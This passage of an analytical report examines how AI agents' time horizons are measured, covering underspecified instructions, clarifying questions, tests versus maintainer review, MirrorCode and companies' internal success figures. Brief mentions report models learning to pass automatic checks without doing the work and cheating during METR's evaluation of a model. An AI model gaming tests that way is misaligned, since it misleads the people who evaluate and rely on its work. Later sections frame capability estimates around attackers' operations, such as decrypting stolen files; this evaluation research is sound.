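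Kim and colleagues added the missing kinds of information back one at a time to see which mattered. For bug fixes, a statement of how the program ought to behave raised success by eight points. For new features, an explanation of why the user wanted them raised it by up to seven. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference. This is roughly what you would expect if agents can find technical facts themselves but can't find out what somebody wants. An agent can often reproduce a crash by running the program, but it can't tell from the code which of two sensible behaviours the owner prefers.

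Thin instructions also hurt performance outside programming. In OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with that of an experienced colleague. In a side experiment, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the short versions and struggled particularly to work out the context for itself. Graders had rated 89% of the full instructions as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as real ones. The full instructions may therefore fairly represent some professional work, while the short ones may be closer to what a hurried manager sends.

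*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger experiment and found far bigger losses. It adapted 48 tasks, mostly command-line and office workflows, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and each of the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context meant details such as which of several data sources to trust or how to submit the result. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory), for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions. The table shows their success rates on the other versions.

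| What the instructions left unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The zero comes largely from the scoring. Huang and colleagues held agents to the original rules even after removing them from the instructions. Without the rules, agents finished the job in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, and broke a rule every time. A stranger to an office would do the same if nobody had mentioned that one of the shared folders was private, though an experienced employee would know. These runs therefore show how much a rule depends on someone passing it on, but little about agents' skill.

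The rows on context are more informative, since an agent can sometimes recover that kind of information by looking around. Agents did look around, and unclear context raised their use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, by more than 60%, a larger increase than any other kind of gap caused. Baseliners also spent extra minutes looking around METR's scrambled folders. But each AM-Bench run had to finish within five minutes, so agents had little time to make up for what they hadn't been told, and a longer limit might have raised their scores.

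METR's formula, with β = 0.86, puts the two software-like experiments on a common scale. The 6.4-point drop that Kim and colleagues measured is equivalent to making the tasks about a third longer, and the drop that Huang and colleagues found for missing context is equivalent to making them about 20 times longer. These sizes are rough because neither team measured β, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between them. The gap arises mainly because Kim and colleagues left out what real users leave out, while Huang and colleagues deliberately removed information that the task depended on.

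Some gaps in instructions also change the kind of mistake agents make. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 families of tasks from real incidents in running company software, and varied how clear the instructions were while keeping the correct action the same. When the instructions didn't make clear which system the user meant, agents tended to act on the wrong one. Hints about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect on what agents did.

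Apart from the one with METR's scrambled folders, these experiments tested only agents. People also do worse when they know less, as the contractors did, so the results don't show that missing information hurts agents more than people.

### Whether asking questions restores performance

A person who gets a vague instruction can ask what it means, so a fairer test lets the agent ask too. In most of these experiments, agents that could ask questions recovered part of what they had lost, and in one case they recovered all of it.

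In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified by removing details such as code and error messages. They then tested six models with the full issue, with the short issue, and with the short issue plus a user they could question, simulated by GPT-4o with access to the full issue. All six models did better with the simulated user than with the short issue alone, but worse than with the full issue. With the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

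Those gains came from runs in which the prompt required the model to ask. Without that requirement, the models rarely asked. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly distinguished vague issues from complete ones 89% of the time and Sonnet 3.5 did so 84% of the time, but the other four models did much worse. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which many real users don't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues when it obtained the file locations and 38% when it didn't. For the newer Sonnet 4, the difference was only about six percentage points, probably because it was better at finding the right files itself.

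In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested newer models on longer tasks. They deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests whether agents can combine many outside tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates jobs in a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to large code bases. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three tries.

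| Benchmark | Model | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, but agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% | 31.8% | 38.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |

The drops in this table mostly reflect how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, not how much agents need complete instructions. They started with tasks that strong models could already do, which is why two of the scores are 100%. They then tested agents on each shortened version and filled half of the MCP-Atlas set with versions that agents had failed every time, so a score much above 50% was hardly possible. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents had failed 31 of the 100 versions every time, and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 69%.

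On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each recovered a little over half of what they had lost. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 recovered completely by asking in 81% of its runs, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing. GPT-5.2's score of 91% is higher than its original 88% because some of the 75 original tasks appear more than once among the 100 shortened ones. On TheAgentCompany, even GPT-5.2, which asked in 87% of runs, gained only 6.5 points. Those tasks were hard to begin with, so knowing what to do was often not enough.

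Pu and colleagues also broke the MCP-Atlas results down by the kind of information that was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded on 92% of the versions that lacked context, meaning domain knowledge, jargon and unstated requirements, compared with 42% when the goal was missing and 37% when constraints were. The 92% looks like 11 successes out of 12, so it may not hold up. But it fits the pattern in METR's repository, where models already knew the general techniques that contractors had to look up. Missing context may hurt agents mainly when it exists in only one workplace and can't be learned from books.

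Asking questions also has drawbacks. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, fewer than half as many as when they told it that the user was waiting to help, and its gain from asking fell by about a third. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analyses 700 vague software tasks, found that success often levelled off or fell as agents asked more. A model trained in that study to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5 while asking three questions per task on average instead of five.

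Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with something vague, such as "the file", could be worse than deleting it. Agents often made confident wrong assumptions about vague phrases, while an obvious gap may have prompted them to ask.

Agents in AM-Bench could ask questions but got no answers. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by assuming that each run containing a question would have matched the same system's average on the complete instructions. Under that assumption, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing and from 19.4% to 29.1% when context was missing. The estimates are low mainly because agents seldom asked. In three of the four harnesses they asked in only about a tenth of runs, and in the fourth in about a quarter.

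All of these tests included someone, real or hypothetical, who knew the missing facts. That is a reasonable model of an employee's request to an assistant, but a poor one of an outsider's work against an organisation, where the people who know those facts are the targets. The results obtained without asking questions are a better guide to the outsider's case, in which the agent has to find the context by exploring.

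### Experienced developers in their own projects

In early 2025, METR tested how AI tools affected people who already had extensive context on their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in mature software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

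Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

Missing context is a natural explanation. A developer with five years on a project knows its unwritten rules, but the AI tool started each task without them. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant describes losing time cleaning up AI code that broke simple project conventions, and adds that stored instructions would have prevented much of this.

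The trial can't confirm that explanation, because it varied access to AI and not the developers' knowledge of their projects. To test it, METR would have had to give the same tasks to people who were new to the code. The trial also measured people working with AI tools, so it doesn't show what an agent can do alone.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second study, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. For those 10, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

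METR thinks these figures understate how much AI was helping by then. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The slowdown in 2025 was measured with tools that developers have since replaced. METR concluded that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

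The second study provides weak evidence about the context explanation. The new developers came from a wider range of projects. Some of these were smaller and younger than those in the first trial, so they should have had less unwritten knowledge for an AI tool to miss. If deep familiarity made the tools unhelpful, the new developers should have gained more than the original 10, but the estimates suggest they gained less. The intervals overlap so much that this difference may mean nothing, and the original developers had more practice with the tools by then. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that context fully explains why the tools were unhelpful.

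### One task, several lengths

In the time-horizon formula, t depends on both the task and the person doing it, as shown by the repair that took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The formula predicts that o1 will succeed 85% of the time on a five-minute task and 35% of the time on an 81-minute one, but o1's actual chance of completing that repair did not depend on whom METR had timed. A horizon in minutes is therefore meaningful only with a description of the people who were timed.

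Baseliners' lack of context makes tasks look longer, but according to Kwa and colleagues, baseliners are probably also more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, and their balance varies by task. Missing context slows a skilled engineer only a little on a self-contained puzzle, but a lot on a one-line change to an unfamiliar system.

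People also gain context as they work. A contractor who had spent 76 minutes learning METR's repository to fix one issue would not need another 76 for the next. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that new employees typically begin to produce value after about a month, once they are well into learning the job, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context as an employee does.

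This matters when an analyst estimates the length of a long operation by adding up the times for its steps. The four METR repairs took contractors 356 minutes in total and maintainers 35. One contractor doing all four in a row would probably have taken somewhere between those two times, because most of the learning would have happened during the first repair. If every step of an operation takes place in the same surroundings, timing a different newcomer on each step counts the learning every time, and the total comes out too long. Timing only insiders leaves the learning out, so the total is too short.

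## Work graded by human judgement instead of automatic tests

Maintainers graded the repairs to METR's repository as they would a colleague's work. Most benchmarks instead use a program that runs the agent's submission and compares the output with the right answer. This kind of grading suits tasks with a known right answer, such as a spelling test, but not work like an essay, which has no answer key.

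Evaluators can use a checking program to grade every attempt quickly and by the same standard. An agent that can run the check while it works can also use it to see how it is doing, fix what failed and try again. A check can serve either purpose without the other. If an evaluator keeps the tests secret until the agent has finished, the agent gets no feedback from them. An agent repairing a program that crashes can see whether it still crashes, even if nobody grades the repair.

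Feedback matters even more in training, because reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. A program can often grade an attempt in seconds. If a person needed ten minutes for each, grading a million attempts would take more than 80 years of full-time work. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning produced the gains in coding and maths, where programs can check solutions, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When someone chooses a research direction, success is ill-defined and may take a year to confirm.

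Automatic checks have a weakness too, because a model can learn to pass them without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

### Eighteen software tasks graded both ways

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares grading by tests with grading by hand on the same software work. It covers 18 issues from two of the open-source projects in METR's trial with experienced developers. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

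The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a basic set of tools. METR installed the software the agent needed and read every issue to make sure an agent could solve it without private knowledge. Both projects hold their discussions in public, so missing context is less likely to explain failures here than in METR's own repository. The agent never saw the tests, which came from the developers who originally fixed the issues. METR threw out runs in which the agent found the original fix online.

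The agent's work passed the tests 38% of the time, with a confidence interval of 19% to 57%. METR then picked one run at random for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge the work into its official code without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, although four had passed every test.

METR looked for five kinds of defect. The counts below follow from its percentages, and two of the tasks needed no documentation.

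| Defect | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Every attempt had at least three of the five defects. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, counting an emoji stored as several codes as one. Its version did the same thing as the human one and passed all the tests. But the agent wrote more code than it needed to, ignored the project's existing function for counting characters, and didn't provide adequate tests or documentation. METR thought a person could fix this in about 15 minutes.

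In 14 of the 15 cases, METR's reviewers agreed with the tests about whether the core function worked. The tests were therefore good at detecting working code, but they didn't measure the rest of the job, which the human maintainers' 1.3 hours had included, so an agent that passed them got credit for the whole task after doing only part of it.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make an agent's attempt mergeable, and 26 minutes if the attempt had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for attempts that failed. These estimates are rough because METR's reviewers, rather than the original developers, made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version. Still, 26 minutes is about a third of the time the whole job took a maintainer, so work that passed the tests was useful but still needed substantial changes.

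METR thinks this helps to explain why AI tools slowed experienced developers down in early 2025, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour and many of the developers' tasks took about that long. The 38% pass rate is close to the 44% expected for a model with a one-hour horizon on a 1.3-hour task, with β = 0.86 as before. METR notes in a footnote that these tasks might be easier than its usual ones of the same length, because people who knew the projects had timed them. The repairs in METR's own repository suggest they are harder, since a job that takes an insider an hour usually takes a newcomer longer.

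One model had no successes in 15 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 18%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the study, *METR Research Update*, warned readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously. METR notes that stdlib and Hypothesis are large, mature projects with unusually high standards, and that better tools or project-specific instructions might have closed some of the gap.

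### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026, this time with real maintainers as reviewers. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI contributions to scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (which generates documentation) and pytest (another testing tool). Agents dating from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025 wrote the contributions to try to resolve issues from SWE-bench Verified.

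METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions.

One half is much higher than the zero out of four in the earlier study, but the two results don't really conflict. If maintainers would accept half of all passing work, they would still reject four passing attempts in a row about one time in 16. The two studies also had different projects and reviewers, and most of the agents were different.

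The effect of a 50% rejection rate on time horizons depends on how often the agent passes the tests, so there is no fixed correction. Suppose an agent passes on 50% of tasks of a given length, and maintainers accept half of those solutions. Its success rate falls to 25%, which in the time-horizon formula is equivalent to making the tasks about 3.6 times longer. If the agent passes on 80% of shorter tasks, the same acceptance rate lowers its success rate to 40%, which is equivalent to making the tasks eight times longer. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work on even the shortest tasks, the agent could never succeed more than 50% of the time, and a 50% horizon would hardly mean anything. To convert the result into hours, METR would need separate acceptance rates for short and long tasks.

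METR doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. A human developer who submits flawed code gets comments and tries again, but the agents had only one attempt. Several of the defects in the 2025 study, such as missing documentation, are the kind that one comment might fix. The study therefore measures how agents perform without a reviewer, which is appropriate for an agent acting alone but too pessimistic for one whose work a capable person checks.

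Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's study of coding benchmarks, *Separating signal from noise*, found that tests taken from pull requests sometimes demand the details of one particular solution, so an agent that solves the problem in a different but valid way fails. Such failures would make automatic scores too low and partly offset the error that maintainers revealed. They don't seem to have occurred in METR's 2025 sample, because the reviewers found the core function missing or wrong in all 11 failed attempts.

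### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In both studies, tests could at least show whether the code worked. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend much more on judgement. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers rated. They also had models score philosophical arguments and compared their scores with people's.

A program can check that an evaluation runs, but not whether it measures anything worth knowing or whether a model could find a shortcut through it. METR's staff design evaluations professionally, so they are well placed to judge both, and their standards are probably high.

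Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks a design that is acceptable or promising, rather than one that METR would actually use. The phrases could also describe a model's overall level, which can be borderline even if none of its designs is useful.

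On either reading, the best models had improved a lot in a year and still hadn't produced anything that METR's staff wanted. But a count of zero is hard to interpret without a human comparison. If METR had asked capable newcomers for designs, its staff might have rejected most of those too.

The argument test compares models with people directly, and is probably the one METR (2026) listed among five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. That test uses *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which contains 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, AI safety, decision theory and politics. Human experts rated each critique overall and on how central its target is to the argument, how strong and correct it is, how clearly it makes its point, and how much of it is padding. A model rates the same critiques, and its score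 depends on how closely its ratings agree with the experts' ratings.

In one measure of agreement, Cooper and colleagues take pairs of critiques of the same argument and check whether the model ranks them in the same order as the human rater did. A mistake counts for more if the rater scored the two critiques far apart.

In one example, an argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports a belief. The moral claim comes in through the second premise, which makes all of her beliefs true, including the moral one. Three human raters gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 missed the error and gave it 0.9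 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. In their tests, more capable models generally did better, but letting models reason at length before answering usually didn't help.

The experts took between 5 and 15 minutes on average to rate a short argument and its critique. People still did better at this than models, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the kind of work rather than its length. If only length mattered, a model with a time horizon of many hours should find the job easy.

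The test has flaws that could make models look either better or worse than they are. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the first model rankings used those ratings as the standard, so a model could lose points for reasonably disagreeing with one person. Cooper and colleagues also added some critiques because their best model-based judges disagreed about them, which made the dataset harder for models than ordinary arguments would be. But critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style.

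How well models judge arguments also affects what companies can train them to do. If no program can check a kind of work, a company can have a second model grade it during training. METR wrote in 2025 that if model judges can give useful feedback on subjective work, the gap between tests and human grading is less likely to be a lasting barrier. But a judge that scores a bad critique 0.9 for strength would reward the model being trained for writing similar critiques.

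In 2025 METR also saw agents make incomplete progress on the softer requirements of software work. It thought their ability to meet these requirements might be improving about as fast as their ability to write working code, but still lagged behind it. The improvement in evaluation design fits that guess but can't confirm it, because a few verbal grades don't give a rate of progress. METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the November update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

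### MirrorCode and checks that the agent can use

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the benchmark on which agents completed tasks worth weeks of human work, is at the opposite extreme. The benchmark, which METR helped to develop, requires an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Its 25 programs include small command-line utilities, bioinformatics tools and interpreters (programs that run other programs). The original's behaviour, its documentation and a set of test examples specify precisely what to build. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. An attempt succeeds only if its output matches the original's exactly on every one of the program's hundreds or thousands of tests.

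By mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with a score of 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, though every model failed on the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to finish a task that Epoch AI and METR think would take a person two to 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could complete only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

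METR suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its main suite because they can check their work against a precise specification. A program scores both, so the scoring method can't be the reason. The important difference is that a MirrorCode agent has about two thirds of the tests while it works, so each failed test shows it what to fix next. If METR is right, MirrorCode shows how much feedback helps agents, but not how well they would do with human graders.

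The size of the advantage is uncertain because it depends on how long the programs would take people. Two to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours of full-time work. METR had not published a horizon for Opus 4.7, but a model with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have about a 16% chance on an 80-hour task and a 3% chance on a 680-hour one. Even if all 25 programs would take people 680 hours, such a model would have about an even chance of finishing at least one, so a single success is weak evidence of an advantage. The 56% overall score is stronger evidence if many of the programs would take people weeks, but weaker if most of the solved ones are short.

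Other differences could also produce the advantage. METR proposed that AI companies may train models on similar tasks. Models may also have seen the source code of some of the original programs during training, if it is public. Budgets matter too. The Decoder reports that other coding benchmarks often allow only $1 to $10 per task, whereas Opus 4.7's 14-hour run cost $251. And an agent can rebuild many programs one feature at a time, so a weeks-long task may be closer to a long series of short ones, a kind of task METR tries to keep out of its main suite.

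Exact matching puts agents at a disadvantage, because a single wrong character anywhere fails the task. A person rebuilding the same program for a client could probably leave a few rare cases slightly wrong.

The LessWrong analysis found no reliable benefit from tasks being easy to check, though the tasks in METR's main suite may be too similar to show one. Giving agents the same MirrorCode programs with and without the test examples could resolve much of this uncertainty. If success fell sharply without the examples, feedback would be the main cause of the agents' success. If it barely changed, familiarity with the programs or the larger budget would be a better explanation.

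Whether feedback explains the MirrorCode results matters for threat models, because some steps of a harmful operation give immediate feedback and others don't. Someone trying to decrypt a stolen file can see at once whether the result is readable, but someone choosing which of 10,000 stolen files to use may not learn for months whether the choice was right. If feedback does explain the results, METR's horizons are probably too low for decrypting the file and too high for choosing among the files.

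### When crude work is enough

Maintainers have good reasons for their standards, because hundreds of people contribute to stdlib and have to read and change each other's code for years. Most of the defects that METR found would make that harder without stopping the program from working. They would matter less to an attacker who only needs the program to work.

In METR's 2025 sample of 15, four succeeded on the tests and none met the merging standard. By the reviewers' own ratings, three succeeded if the only requirement is a working core function. For someone who needs a program to work once and doesn't care whether anyone can read the code afterwards, the tests gave nearly the right count. An assessor who used the merging standard for such a step would greatly underestimate the danger.

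Maintainers may reject code because it doesn't solve the problem or because it is badly written, and only the first reason would matter to most attackers. The rejection rate of one half in the March 2026 study is therefore probably too high an estimate of how often passing code would fail an attacker.

Some harmful work needs qualities that neither tests nor maintainers look for. An intruder's program may have to run undetected on machines its author has never seen. A crash on the target's server may alert the defenders and end the operation, whereas a crash on a developer's laptop wastes only a minute. One of the agent's fixes for Hypothesis worked in the ordinary case but ignored custom settings that users might have added. Whether a flaw like that matters depends on where the program has to run.

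Crude work also causes more trouble in long operations than in short ones. METR argues that documentation and code quality become more useful as projects grow, though it acknowledges that agents may need them less than people do because they remember more and type faster. An agent can ignore both when it writes a program to use once, but if it builds on its own work for weeks, it may spend much of its time working out what it did earlier.

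Some steps consist entirely of judgement. A mediocre plan for an operation might still work, and an attacker who would be satisfied with any of 50 targets doesn't need to find the best one. But if a step depends on a sound new idea, as designing an evaluation does, a rough attempt may be worthless. Human grading is a better guide than automatic tests for steps that depend on judgement, provided the graders know how good the result has to be.

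The usefulness of an agent's output also depends on who finishes the work. If the threat model is a skilled person working with an agent, repair time is a better measure than whether anyone would accept the output unchanged. METR's figure of 26 minutes of repair on a 1.3-hour job suggests that the agent saves a lot of time, even though its unrepaired work was unacceptable. A novice who can't recognise the faults may get no benefit from the same output.

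An analyst who lowers the standard for success should also lower the estimate of how long the task takes a person. If finishing touches take a third of a 78-minute job, a crude version would take about 52 minutes. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the formula predicts a 44% chance of success at 78 minutes and 53% at 52. Using the full time for a step that needs only the crude version therefore underestimates the model.

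## What AI companies measure on their own day-to-day work

Researchers chose and prepared the tasks in the tests described so far. AI companies also record how well agents do the jobs employees give them during ordinary work, when nobody has tidied the instructions or written a scoring program. OpenAI and Google have both published such figures, which imply far shorter time horizons than METR's.

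### How OpenAI measured success on delegated work

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on tasks that staff in its research organisation had given to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, rather than timing people as METR does. It left out tasks whose outcomes were uncertain.

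Success rates generally rose over the period, but in the previous six months people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the follow-up used an updated method and gave the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The table shows those rates and the horizons they imply, calculated by fitting the time-horizon formula to the two groups of tasks, with each group placed at the geometric mean of its limits (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

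| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon for October is reliable in that it lies close to the lengths of the tasks OpenAI measured. The 80% horizon is extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour, so it depends heavily on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In October the success rate fell slowly (β = 0.66), which makes the 80% horizon one-eighth as long as the 50% horizon. In METR's early 2025 tests, it was between one-sixth and one-quarter as long.

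The 16-minute horizon refers to what agents finish four times in five with no help. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an automated "research intern", because the intern works under human direction. The intern can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Success also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, this gap would equal the drop in success expected from making a task about 17 times longer (with β = 0.86, as before). An average over all of OpenAI's research work is therefore a poor guide to how well agents do on any one job.

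OpenAI also interviewed researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". Models also did worst on judgement in METR's November tests.

### Google's and Anthropic's figures

In October, Google published the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a summary of how the company built and tested the model. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the card's figures imply an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on real work. As with OpenAI's 16 minutes, it is unclear whether human help counts as failure, whose working time the minutes represent, and which tasks staff chose to hand over.

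Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end speedup from AI in the company's own research. It concluded that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

Human involvement doesn't mean the agents would have failed alone. A developer who adds one sentence of guidance halfway through is involved, even if the agent would have finished the job anyway. Some developers probably stay involved out of habit or because they want to understand the code. The finding is better evidence of how people at Google work with agents than of what the agents could do unaided.

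Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent, so that many tiny jobs don't dominate the total, but some of the underlying ratings come from Claude itself. The figure doesn't translate into a time horizon, because it measures a share of the work and not how often the model succeeds at tasks of a given length.

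### Naam's comparison

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' figures with estimates from benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam, an author and investor, argues that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks and that the best-known forecasts of AI progress are therefore badly wrong.

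These ratios are "model-matched", meaning that each compares a company's internal horizon with a benchmark estimate for the same model. Naam also gives larger ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, based on an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. The matched ratios are fairer, because the larger ones may compare one company's agents with another company's stronger model.

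The OpenAI side of the comparison holds up. Faisal reports that Naam used an adjusted horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, which matches the formula's result for OpenAI's October success rates. A ratio of 33 then implies a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours. Naam's larger ratio implies an internal horizon of 12 minutes instead of 16, but the difference hardly matters for a gap this large.

The evidence for the Google ratio is weaker. Dividing 26.7 hours by 177 gives nine minutes, the same horizon that Faisal reports, but both numbers come from Naam's analysis, so the match shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

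### What makes the gap look too wide

For the benchmark side, Naam estimated METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of using METR's measurements. The ECI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, which Naam converted into a horizon. The conversion is least reliable for strong models, because METR warned that its earlier suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

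On METR's newer suite, which has longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Faisal, relaying a report by The Information, puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. If 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the equivalent 80% horizons are roughly five to eight hours. Naam's matched estimate for OpenAI is therefore only a little high, but the 26.7 hours behind the larger ratios is at least three times too long. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which weakens METR's new figures.

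Some tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use data it has no permission to open. METR's tasks are meant to have solutions. A few impossible tasks lower a 50% horizon only a little but lower an 80% horizon a lot, because they make up much of the 20% of failures that the 80% standard allows. If one in ten of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, the agents' 80% horizon on the rest would be 26 minutes instead of 16.

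The estimates of human time probably contain errors too. If the two-to-four-hour group includes tasks that really take half an hour and others that take ten hours, success will seem to fall more slowly with task length than it does, and the estimated 80% horizon will be too short. With METR's steeper slope of 0.86, OpenAI's October figures imply an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

Researchers also sometimes correct an agent that would probably have succeeded, because they are in a hurry or have changed their minds about what they want. OpenAI's November rates count only tasks finished without help, so these tasks count as failures, which widens the gap. The September method would have the opposite error, because it counted tasks as successes even when people had helped.

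The adjustment that could matter most is for how well the worker knows the code. METR's horizons are in hours of work by newcomers. If OpenAI estimated the time its own researchers would need, its estimates are too short for a fair comparison, because those researchers already know the code. In METR's repository, contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers to make the same repairs. Adding 80 minutes to OpenAI's 16 gives a horizon of 96 minutes and lowers the ratio from 33 to between five and six.

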